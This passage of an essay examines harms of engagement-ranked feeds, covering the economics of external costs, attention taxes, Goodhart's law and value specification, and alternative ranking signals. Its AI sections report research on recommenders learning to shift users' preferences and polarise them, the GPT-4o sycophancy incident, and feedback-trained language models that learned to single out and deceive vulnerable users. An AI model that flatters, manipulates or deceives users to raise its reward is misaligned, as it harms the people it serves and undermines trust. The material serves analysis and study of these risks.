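| | Others use TikTok | Others quit |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| Student quits | −$79 | $0 |

The average student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do. But when they all use it, the average student ends up at −$24, instead of the $0 they would have if nobody used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The Instagram figures follow the same pattern, with −$6 and −$53 in the first column and $37 and $0 in the second.

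A product can therefore be popular with people who wish it didn't exist. The first users join because they like it. As more people join, those who stay away miss out on more, and eventually people sign up mainly to avoid being left out. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it, and 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out.

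The trials in which people quit Facebook one at a time couldn't detect the effect of everyone else's use. Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure that effect, though they measured it in dollars rather than by any distress it caused. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which students valued even when the choice covered everyone. So the negative values for TikTok and Instagram don't just reflect a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

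The results still need some caution. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The mass shutdown depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students, which the researchers never managed, so nobody experienced the situation they were pricing. In the Instagram experiment, students put the chance of the shutdown happening at about 45 per cent.

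Users also disagreed more than the averages show. The median Instagram user placed a small positive value on everyone keeping the app. When asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60 per cent who would give up money for a shared break. Many students may want a month off TikTok without wanting it to disappear.

The experiment doesn't show that engagement ranking causes the trap, either. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that feeds and notifications can deepen the trap by promoting whatever people most fear missing, but doesn't test this.

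### Three rules for assigning the cost

Economists and lawyers have three well-known ways to decide who should bear an external cost. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou argued for taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others, so that whoever profits from it takes the harm into account. This is the usual economic case for making polluters pay.

Ronald Coase objected in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that preventing harm to one party harms the other. A noisy workshop disturbs the doctor next door, but silencing it harms the workshop's owner. If the law settles who has the right to decide, and bargaining costs nothing, the two will agree on the cheapest solution whoever holds the right, which will determine only who pays. Coase knew that real bargaining is often expensive.

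In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, which may not be the one that seems to have caused it.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A ranking that favours replies earns a platform an extra $60,000 a year. It also spreads false rumours that cost 1,000 local businesses $100 each, or $100,000 in total. The platform could drop the ranking and lose the $60,000, or each business could pay $30, a total of $30,000, for a service that catches rumours before they do any damage.

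| Rule | Ranking | Platform | Businesses | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and nobody takes precautions | Kept | +$60,000 | −$100,000 | −$40,000 |
| Pigou: $100,000 tax on the ranking | Dropped | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Coase: businesses can forbid the ranking | Kept | +$20,000 | +$10,000 | +$30,000 |
| Coase: platform can rank as it likes | Kept | +$60,000 | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Calabresi: businesses bear the loss | Kept | +$60,000 | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |

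In the third row, the platform pays each business $40 to accept the ranking, and the business spends $30 of that on the service. The tax does worse because the government didn't account for the service when setting it.

The cost of negotiating can easily prevent this bargain, however. At $50 per business, the platform would have to spend at least $80,000 to keep a ranking worth $60,000, so it would drop the ranking.

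Calabresi's answer would also change if an engineer found that the platform could prevent the harm for $10,000 by briefly holding back posts that accuse a business so that someone could check them. The platform would then be the cheapest avoider and should bear the cost. A tax on the actual harm would lead it to make the same change. Bargaining might not, because a business would rather spend $30 on the service than $50 on negotiations.

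Real platforms probably resemble this second version more often. They can test a ranking change on a million users and see who gets hurt, whereas a restaurant owner may not learn about a rumour until customers stop coming. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued in 1972 that the cost should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act. The platform is usually best placed to do this when the harm depends on ranking.

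*To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026) proposes a related test for harm to users. A company would be liable for an addictive design if a safer one was available that wouldn't sacrifice more usefulness than it added. Liability would also depend on whether the harm could have been prevented with little sacrifice, but not on whether someone else could have prevented it with less.

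Bargaining is least promising when the harm is spread over many people. Students who want TikTok gone could in theory compensate those who want to keep it and still come out ahead. But each student would rather let the others pay, and anyone who quit would be tempted to return. Some of the researchers behind the trap experiment have founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media. They acknowledge that it may not catch on.

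### A tax on attention

Belgroun and colleagues want to apply Pigou's rule to platforms that sell attention. The platforms would pay the tax, unlike in Uganda, which taxed social media users in 2018. In theory, the tax on each unit of attention would be:

T = SMC − PMC

Private marginal cost (PMC) is the platform's own cost of capturing one more unit of attention, and social marginal cost (SMC) is the full cost to society. Both are measured at the amount of attention that platforms would sell if they had to pay for all the harm they cause. SMC minus PMC is the harm that one more unit does to other people.

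Nobody knows how large that harm is, so Belgroun and colleagues fall back on a formula that Carnovale and Ramirez proposed in 2022. It charges the platform for each user's time above a threshold, at a rate based on what the platform earns from the extra time. They suggest adding a charge for notifications above a second threshold:

tax = Σ [f(minutes over threshold) + g(notifications over threshold)]

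The sum runs over all users, and either part is zero for a user who stays below that threshold.

Suppose a platform earns 20 cents an hour from each user, and a tax takes all the revenue from a user's time beyond an hour a day. If a user stays for 90 minutes, the platform owes 10 cents in tax, which is all it earned in the last half hour. It therefore no longer gains by keeping anyone past the hour. If the government also charges a cent for each notification after the fifth, sending that user twelve costs the platform another 7 cents.

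A simpler tax on advertising revenue would affect ranking less. According to Walsh in *The case for taxing digital advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson propose a 50 per cent tax on annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. If one feed earns $110,000 a day and another earns $100,000, a 50 per cent tax leaves $55,000 and $50,000, so the company still chooses the first. The tax does give the company a reason to sell subscriptions instead of advertising, which is largely what Acemoglu and Johnson want.

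Suggested tax rates vary widely because nobody has measured the harm. In *Attention Capitalism*, Newman (2026) compares Maryland's tax on digital advertising, which rises to 10 per cent for the largest firms, with American cigarette taxes, which average about 37 per cent of the retail price. He thinks a tax meant to cover social harm should be well above ordinary sales tax. But a government can't use evidence on cigarettes to work out how much an hour of Instagram harms people who aren't using it.

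An hour of social media can also benefit outsiders. Someone without an account may hear about a flood warning or a corrupt mayor from a neighbour who saw the news in a feed. If an hour does 5 cents of harm to third parties and 3 cents of good, the correct tax is 2 cents. If it does 7 cents of good, the same reasoning implies a subsidy. Belgroun and colleagues accept that an exact calculation would have to include such benefits. Taxing only use above a threshold helps somewhat, since a flood warning probably reaches people long before their third hour of scrolling.

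The objection that a tax on time ignores content is harder to answer. The platform would pay the same tax on an hour of harassment as on an hour of bicycle-repair lessons, and a user can pass on a rumour in ten seconds, well below the threshold. The legal scholar Kathleen DeLaney Thomas also favours a tax on time. Narotzki, in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, defends it on the grounds that the harm comes from business models built to maximise attention. That may be true of compulsive use, but the restaurant owner's loss depends on what people read and believe.

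Justice Everywhere's *'Polluter Pays'* proposes a levy based on content instead. Auditors with access to a company's data would calculate how often it exposes people to harmful material, and the tax rate would rise with that figure. This would match the tax to the harm much better. But someone would have to decide which lawful posts count as harmful, and a government could easily use the tax to discourage posts it dislikes.

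A time threshold would also do little about the collective trap, because ten minutes a day may be enough to keep up with friends' plans. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss a tax on use itself. It would help non-users, but people who stayed would find fewer of their friends there. They think some tax would have made the students in their experiment better off overall, though they don't claim to know the right rate for everyone else.

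### Is an unpaid cost a wrong?

Economists treat an unpaid external cost as a sign of inefficiency, but inefficiency doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. If five friends go hiking without a sixth, she may be miserable, but they haven't taken anything she was entitled to. The same is largely true of students who stay on Instagram when a classmate leaves.

The company is in a different position if it sets out to make leaving painful. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that firms can increase demand this way without improving their product. They mention that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them. These are fairly mild examples, since a cinema also keeps out people without tickets. A notification written to make a lapsed user feel excluded is worse, because it is meant to create the discomfort that the app then relieves.

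An efficient arrangement can also be unfair. Under Calabresi's rule in the first version of the example, the businesses pay $30,000 a year to defend themselves against rumours that earn the platform $60,000. A restaurant owner could accept that this is the cheapest solution and still ask why she should pay for it.

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock through a violent storm, which damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the shipowner pay because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, a platform might be justified in keeping a ranking that helps millions of people and still owe something to the few it injures. A Pigouvian tax wouldn't compensate the restaurant owner, since the money goes to the government.

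Some harms aren't acceptable even if the company pays for them. If it knows that a ranking change will expose a family to death threats, setting aside money for compensation doesn't make the change permissible.

Until a law requires payment, a company can't reasonably owe money for every diffuse harm, because nobody could work out how much a feed has harmed the voters of Ohio, or which of them to compensate. But the company should investigate harm to outsiders, because often nobody else has the data. When it can identify the victim of a rumour, it should send a correction to the people who saw the rumour, and if its ranking did much to spread it, the company should cover at least part of the victim's loss.

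The company may answer that a competitor would take its users if it acted alone. That is a good argument for a law that binds every platform. It is also a fair excuse for not making a change that would ruin the business, but not for refusing to spend $10,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm to other people.

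## Is engagement ranking a failure to give a machine the right values?

A restaurant owner's losses affect how a system ranks only if its builders include those losses in its objective. Value specification is the task of stating an objective for a machine that serves the people it affects. AI safety researchers often cite engagement ranking as a failure of value specification. On their account, builders wanted feeds that people would be glad to have but couldn't measure that, so they used clicks and viewing time as a proxy. The systems then became very good at producing both.

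The traditional warning is the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective but misses its purpose, such as copying another student's homework to get a good mark.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways this can happen in a 2018 paper, and feeds offer examples of them all:

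- Selecting for a high score also selects for errors. If a system picks the 35 highest-scoring posts from thousands, many will be posts whose appeal it has overestimated.
- A relationship that normally holds can fail at the extremes. Someone who watches for half an hour is probably enjoying it, but someone still watching at four in the morning may just be unable to sleep.
- Raising the measure may do nothing for the goal. People watch for longer when they enjoy something, but autoplay can also make them watch for longer without enjoying it more.
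- Other people learn to exploit the measure. When replies raise a post's score, some users write posts just to provoke replies.

Stronger optimisation makes these problems worse, so they matter more for a feed than for a newspaper editor who checks the sales figures.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that an incomplete objective can eventually do more harm than good. In their model, a person uses a machine to improve the world, under these assumptions:

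- The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- The machine keeps going until it has pushed its objective as high as possible, and nobody changes the objective.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further to get a little more of one the objective includes.

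That isn't always a bad outcome, since the gains might be worth the loss. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the machine will eventually leave the person below any chosen level of well-being, however low. The first is that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the objective includes and however the machine works.

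Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four attributes, but three are enough to show what happens. Suppose a designer cares equally about advertising revenue (*r*), the quality of engagement (*q*) and the well-being of the community (*w*). Users' limited attention restricts the feed to combinations where r² + q² + w² is at most 81. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designer tells the machine to maximise r + q.

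| Stage | r | q | w | Machine's score (r + q) | True value (r + q + w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Best point | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Gains lost | 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Well-being used up | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The machine's score rises at every stage, so a designer who watched only the score would see steady progress, but the true value rises slightly and then falls below where it began. Early on, the feed has plenty of well-being and little revenue, so moving attention from well-being to revenue is worthwhile. By the third row, moving a little more loses twice as much value as it adds. Well-being can't fall below zero in this example, but the theorem also covers cases where the omitted attribute can keep falling, and then the loss has no fixed limit.

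Some of these assumptions fit real feeds well. Engagement leaves out much of what people care about, and posts compete for limited attention. But the good qualities of a feed don't always compete with one another. In the Twitter audit, choosing the less hostile of two posts that readers wanted equally cut hostility sharply without making the feed a worse match for their stated preferences. Platforms also change their weights often, and unhappy users can leave, so the optimisation may stop well short of the limit. One concern in NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem is a good reason not to leave a fixed, incomplete objective running indefinitely, but it doesn't show whether a particular feed has passed its best point.

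Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The machine could hold every omitted attribute at its current level, which in the example would leave the feed unchanged. Or people could keep reviewing the results and changing the objective. They prove that this brings steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing, works slowly compared with the reviews, and always optimises the attributes that currently matter most. But to choose those attributes, someone has to know roughly how high well-being is, and the designer left well-being out of the objective because it was so hard to measure.

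*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's objective to a contract, since neither can cover every situation. Contracts between people work partly because law and shared customs fill the gaps. A removal worker told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. A ranking system that maximises replies has no comparable laws or customs to fill the gaps in its objective, so its builders have to supply something that does.

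### Raising the score by changing the user

In the example above, people's values stay the same and the feed serves them badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a different worry in *Human Compatible* (2019), which is that a system could raise its score by changing the people it serves. The argument goes like this:

1. How often people click depends on their interests and beliefs.
2. What they see can change those interests and beliefs.
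3. Some interests and beliefs make people easier to please, perhaps because more content caters to them.
4. So a system that maximises clicks over a long period can do better by moving people towards those interests and beliefs.

A system can learn to change people's beliefs without any concept of a belief, because it only has to learn that certain sequences of posts lead to more clicks later. The worry is therefore mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A system trained only to get the next click isn't rewarded for giving up that click to change someone in a way that brings more clicks later.

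*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a simulation to test whether a recommender system would learn to tamper with its users. The system recommends 30 political posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing posts from the other side makes left-wing and right-wing users keener on their own side.

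Polarising users can increase clicks, as some rough arithmetic shows. One simulated user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. In the simulation, the user's click rate on left-wing posts can rise to 75 per cent. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise it that far, they would bring only 1 click, but the next 20 left-wing posts would bring 15, for a total of 16.

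The trained system followed much the same strategy. It spent about a quarter of each session identifying which side a user was on, then mostly showed posts from the opposite side, and spent the second half showing posts from the user's own side. It did this even with types of users it hadn't been trained on. It showed centrist posts to centrists, whom opposing posts didn't affect. A crude rule earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for ten rounds and then sticking with the most successful one, but repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy.

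Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, citing research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more extreme. When the large Facebook experiment replaced some like-minded content, people saw more from the other side, but their attitudes didn't measurably change. The simulation shows that a system can learn to exploit such an effect if it exists, but real people may not react this way.

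Engineers could also create the incentive by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can reduce its prediction errors either by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. It might make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. They regard this as a kind of cheating, because the system has changed the task it was supposed to solve.

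In tests by Krueger and colleagues, systems trained with standard methods based only on immediate results usually didn't cheat. That changed when the researchers trained many copies of a system at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The objective was the same, but this selection favoured copies that had made their later task easier. In a simulated recommender, it produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The researchers stress that they built the simulation so that users' interests would drift, and that the experiment showed only that the training method could increase the drift. Moving systems between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused, solved the problem in the simplest tests but not in the simulated recommender.

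Ordinary product testing may have a similar effect. X's published formula scores a person's likely responses to one post, so it doesn't directly reward changing that person. But if a company tests ten versions of such a formula for a month and keeps the one with the highest use at the end, it may be choosing the version that changed its users most.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect, before a recommender goes live, how it would change users' tastes. They trained a model on records of past recommendations and choices, then used it to predict these changes under a new recommender. They also judged each recommender's choices by three standards: the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

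| Simulated recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the other two standards added | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored best when judged by users' tastes at the time, because it had moved those tastes towards ones it could satisfy. Judged by users' original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. Adding the other standards to its objective largely fixed this. The change reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but an advertising business would find hard to accept. They designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from changing its users, and they acknowledge that real settings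 may differ.

### Have real platforms done this?

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues has since shown that a deployed ranking system can change opinions while raising engagement. The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Among those who began with the time-ordered feed, 11.7 per cent of people assigned to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed.

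But these changes may have been a side effect of showing engaging posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering only if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change people's preferences. The experiment on X didn't test that, and anyone outside the company would find it hard to test.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour and adjusted their feeds. The platform became more engaging as a result, and the effect lasted after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a brief change in behaviour can have lasting effects through a live recommender. However, the campaign, not the recommender,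 started the process, and the recommender may only have discovered interests people already had.

Deployed recommenders can therefore change people's opinions and learn from changes in their behaviour. No one knows whether any of them has learned to change people because doing so raises its score.

### When is a change of taste manipulation?

Recommenders often change people's tastes in ways they welcome. Someone may come to love jazz because Spotify kept suggesting it. Carroll and colleagues choose some changes that seem safe, such as those that would follow from random recommendations, and flag anything very different for investigation. They don't try to define manipulation. Their method might flag the new love of jazz too, and they accept that it will penalise some harmless changes.

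*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the more general problem of systems that can change what people want. The same outcome can then be good by people's old preferences but bad by their new ones. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment in such cases. Each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Suppose a woman likes cookery videos, and her feed could introduce her to something new. By her present tastes, an hour of cookery is worth 6 and an hour of the new videos is worth 2. By the tastes she would acquire, cookery is worth 3 and the new videos are worth 9. Her present tastes count against the change and her future tastes in favour of it. But these numbers could be the same whether the new videos teach her chess or convince her that vaccines contain microchips, so a rule based only on the numbers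 can't allow the chess and forbid the conspiracy theory.

How the change happens must also matter. Krueger and colleagues note that we don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. One useful test is whether the person would still accept the change after learning how the feed had produced it. A new chess player probably would, but the left-wing user in the simulation might not if she learned that the system had shown her right-wing posts because they made her more partisan.

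This test can fail because successful indoctrination can leave people grateful for it. It also helps to ask whether the change depended on false claims or on keeping someone away from information that might have changed their mind.

We also normally think of manipulators as having a purpose, but a recommender system has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition replaces purpose with a test of whether a post's effect on the user explains why the system learned to show it. A feed might therefore change people's politics without manipulating them, if that effect isn't why it learned to show those posts. If an owner adjusted the ranking to produce that change, the owner would be the manipulator.

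### Chatbots trained for approval

Chatbots can go wrong in the same way when their makers train them on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals rate the model's responses, and their relative weights shape its behaviour, much as the weights in X's formula shape a feed. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

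The small group of users who tested the update also seemed to like it, and the automated checks generally looked good, though none of the release checks specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

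Manipulation is harder to notice when a model targets only some users than when it flatters everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations from such a population would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Adding safety training and using other models to filter the training data helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

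OpenAI has said it doesn't want to repeat social media's mistakes. In a 2025 statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, it said it was not trying to maximise the time people spent with ChatGPT. It has since begun testing advertisements, which it says don't change the chatbot's answers (*Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT*, 2026, the Romanian version of its announcement). In May 2026 it planned to extend the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

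Advisor Perspectives (2026) doubts that OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent will be easy to keep or to check. Advertising gives the company a new reason to want longer conversations. OpenAI could also keep the promise in training and still favour versions that people use more. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it compared new models partly by looking at "usage patterns". Choosing between models this way could reward the same behaviour as training for time spent, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

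### Misaligned machines or misaligned owners?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from misaligned AI. The usual objection is that recommender systems work as intended. A company wants the advertising revenue that engagement brings in, and the system produces engagement. On this view, if users or bystanders suffer, the fault lies in what the company wants.

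The answer depends largely on whom the machine is supposed to serve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow this to be the user, the designer or the company, and the designer in their example cares about the community as well as revenue. If the company cares only about revenue, and the objective fully captures revenue, then the objective omits nothing the company wants and the theorem doesn't apply. A feed can therefore be misaligned with its users even when it is aligned with the company that owns it.

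*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system can do exactly what its operator intends and still harm society. A user wants meaningful connection. The recommender records this as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and it reaches the market as quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the user wanted.

A company's reaction to bad results is often a good guide to whether they were a mistake. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, even though users who tested it had seemed to like it. This suggests the training objective didn't match what the company wanted, although bad publicity also gave it a commercial reason to act. Meta, by contrast, reportedly wanted more growth and so reversed many of its 2020 election measures against untrustworthy news. If so, it knew how to improve the feed in this respect but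 chose growth instead.

Engagement is sometimes a bad proxy even for what the owner wants. In the model with an impulsive and a reflective self, if a company makes its feed too hard to stop scrolling, its users eventually quit. Companies also can't intend effects that nobody has foreseen. These can reasonably be called failures of value specification. But once a company understands a harm and could cheaply prevent it, blaming the machine's objective becomes an excuse.

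The analogy is also weaker when people use it to predict the dangers of more advanced AI. Many researchers fear systems that resist correction, whereas X's engineers can change what their feed favours by editing a configuration file. Feeds are a useful warning about optimising a poor proxy, but much weaker evidence that people will lose control of their machines.

### Can a ranking system be a moral agent?

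Blaming the machine would make sense only if it were a moral agent, something that can itself act rightly or wrongly. Machine ethics is the field that studies whether machines can be moral agents and how to make them behave ethically. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine in 2006:

- An ethical-impact agent affects people for better or worse, as a watch does if it makes someone punctual.
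- An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design, such as a cash machine that gives out the right money.
- An explicit ethical agent can represent ethical considerations and use them to decide what to do.
- A full ethical agent can also justify its decisions, and has the consciousness, intentions and free will that people normally have.

Every widely used feed has an ethical impact. X's also has some built-in safeguards, such as a penalty for posts that people are likely to report. But its ranking model predicts what people will do and does not represent whether a post would wrong someone. A platform could bring its feed closer to an explicit ethical agent by using a language model to assess whether each post is fair to the people it describes. The platform would still choose the instructions and decide how much weight to give the assessments.

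Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can adapt its own rules. A feed that keeps learning could meet these conditions. They think such a machine can be a source of good or evil without being responsible in the way a person is, so it makes sense to correct it or switch it off, but not to blame it. Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that computer systems are part of the moral world but aren't moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own and their purposes come from the people who design and use them.

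For a ranking system, this disagreement has little practical effect. Switching off a harmful feed may be sensible, but it doesn't compensate the restaurant owner. She needs someone who can understand her complaint and put things right.

A harder problem is that nobody might be to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap" when a machine learns behaviour that its makers couldn't predict. This could happen with feeds, since no engineer decides which post each person sees. But engineers and managers choose the objective, the training data and the tests, and they can examine the overall results even if they can't predict individual recommendations. The gap is widest when a new system has an effect that nobody could reasonably have expected, and it narrows once the company has evidence of that effect and keeps the system running.

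### The case for thick models of value

If engagement is a poor description of what people value, builders could try to give machines a better one. Edelman and colleagues argue that ordinary preference data will never be enough for this. A record of choices doesn't distinguish between impulse, addiction, social pressure and deeply held values. It can show that someone chose their career over their friends, but not whether they did so out of ambition or fear of their boss.

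Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices people make when addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as addiction or good information, and preferences alone can't settle that.

They also think it isn't enough to write values down, as AI companies do when they tell a chatbot to be "helpful". If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean giving them, refusing or explaining the subject. The word alone doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty.

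Edelman and colleagues favour "thick" models of value, which include an account of what values are and how they fit together. Such a model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. It should distinguish lasting values from passing urges, apply familiar values to new situations, and represent things people value together, such as trust within a community. It should also help distinguish a considered change of mind from one produced by pressure or manipulation, which the scores in the cookery example couldn't do.

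One method, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others, uses a chatbot to interview people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone might say they would look for kind or supportive words, and the method treats these criteria as the person's values. Asking participants which outcome they prefer would probably divide them along political lines. For a feed, a similar interview might show that by "connection" someone means hearing from a few old friends when something important happens to them, which time spent on the app would measure very poorly.

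Critics can object that a thick model gives its designers too much power. Edelman and colleagues say they want to specify only the structure of values, as a grammar does for a language, and leave the content to users. But deciding that someone has expressed a "fleeting fad" instead of a value already means judging what matters in that person's life. A user who really wants an evening of celebrity gossip shouldn't have to justify it.

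The approach is also still mostly theoretical, and Edelman and colleagues say that few working examples exist. Goodhart's law would still apply even with a good description of someone's values, because the platform would need a way to measure whether its feed was serving those values. If it counted messages between old friends, for instance, it could raise the count by sending people constant reminders to write to each other.

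## What could platforms optimise instead, and who should choose?

Builders have alternatives to ranking by engagement, and large platforms already mix some of them with engagement, so builders can't be excused on the grounds that they have nothing better to use. The alternatives differ in what they cost the company and in whose judgement they use instead of clicks.

### Survey answers and signals of quality

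The most direct alternative is to ask people. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video, and Facebook has asked whether a post was worth their time. Few users see any one question, so a platform trains a model on the answers to predict each user's answer for each post, then adds the prediction to the post's ranking score.

In the earlier example, a weight of 10 on replies put the angry political claim first with a score of 1.50, ahead of the photograph with 0.69 and the brake guide with 0.36. Suppose a model also predicts a 20 per cent chance that the user would call the claim worth their time, 60 per cent for the photograph and 80 per cent for the guide. If the platform adds this prediction to each score with a weight of 3, the guide leads with 2.76, followed by the photograph with 2.49 and the claim with 2.10, even though the weight on replies has not changed.

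*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with the experience of staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using predicted survey answers to rank content. The predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means its model explains only about 4 per cent of the variation. Even weak predictions can be useful over millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added "worth your time" predictions to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

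Other signals are based on the item itself, regardless of who is viewing it. YouTube uses a classifier to spot sensational tabloid videos, and Facebook has checked how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook. A platform can also stop rewarding engagement where it is most misleading. In 2021 Facebook removed the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### Approval from both sides

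Bridging-based ranking promotes items that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method, which they developed at Twitter. Nobody tells the system who is on the left or the right. It works out each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, placing people who rate notes alike close together on a scale. It then predicts each rating:

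predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so it accounts for the approval a note gets just for taking the rater's side. The note's helpfulness is the approval left over. In 2022 Twitter showed a note to the public if its helpfulness was at least 0.40.

The system calculates values that predict the ratings well, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so the system attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before helpfulness.

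Suppose 80 raters on the left each have a viewpoint of −1, and 20 raters on the right each have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally lenient, the baseline is 0.2, and a rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful".

| Note | Left says helpful | Right says helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a conservative politician | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 79% | −0.40 | 0.35 | No |
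| Corrects a figure and links to the source | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Rated only by the left | 80 of 80 | No ratings | 100% | −0.67 | 0.13 | No |

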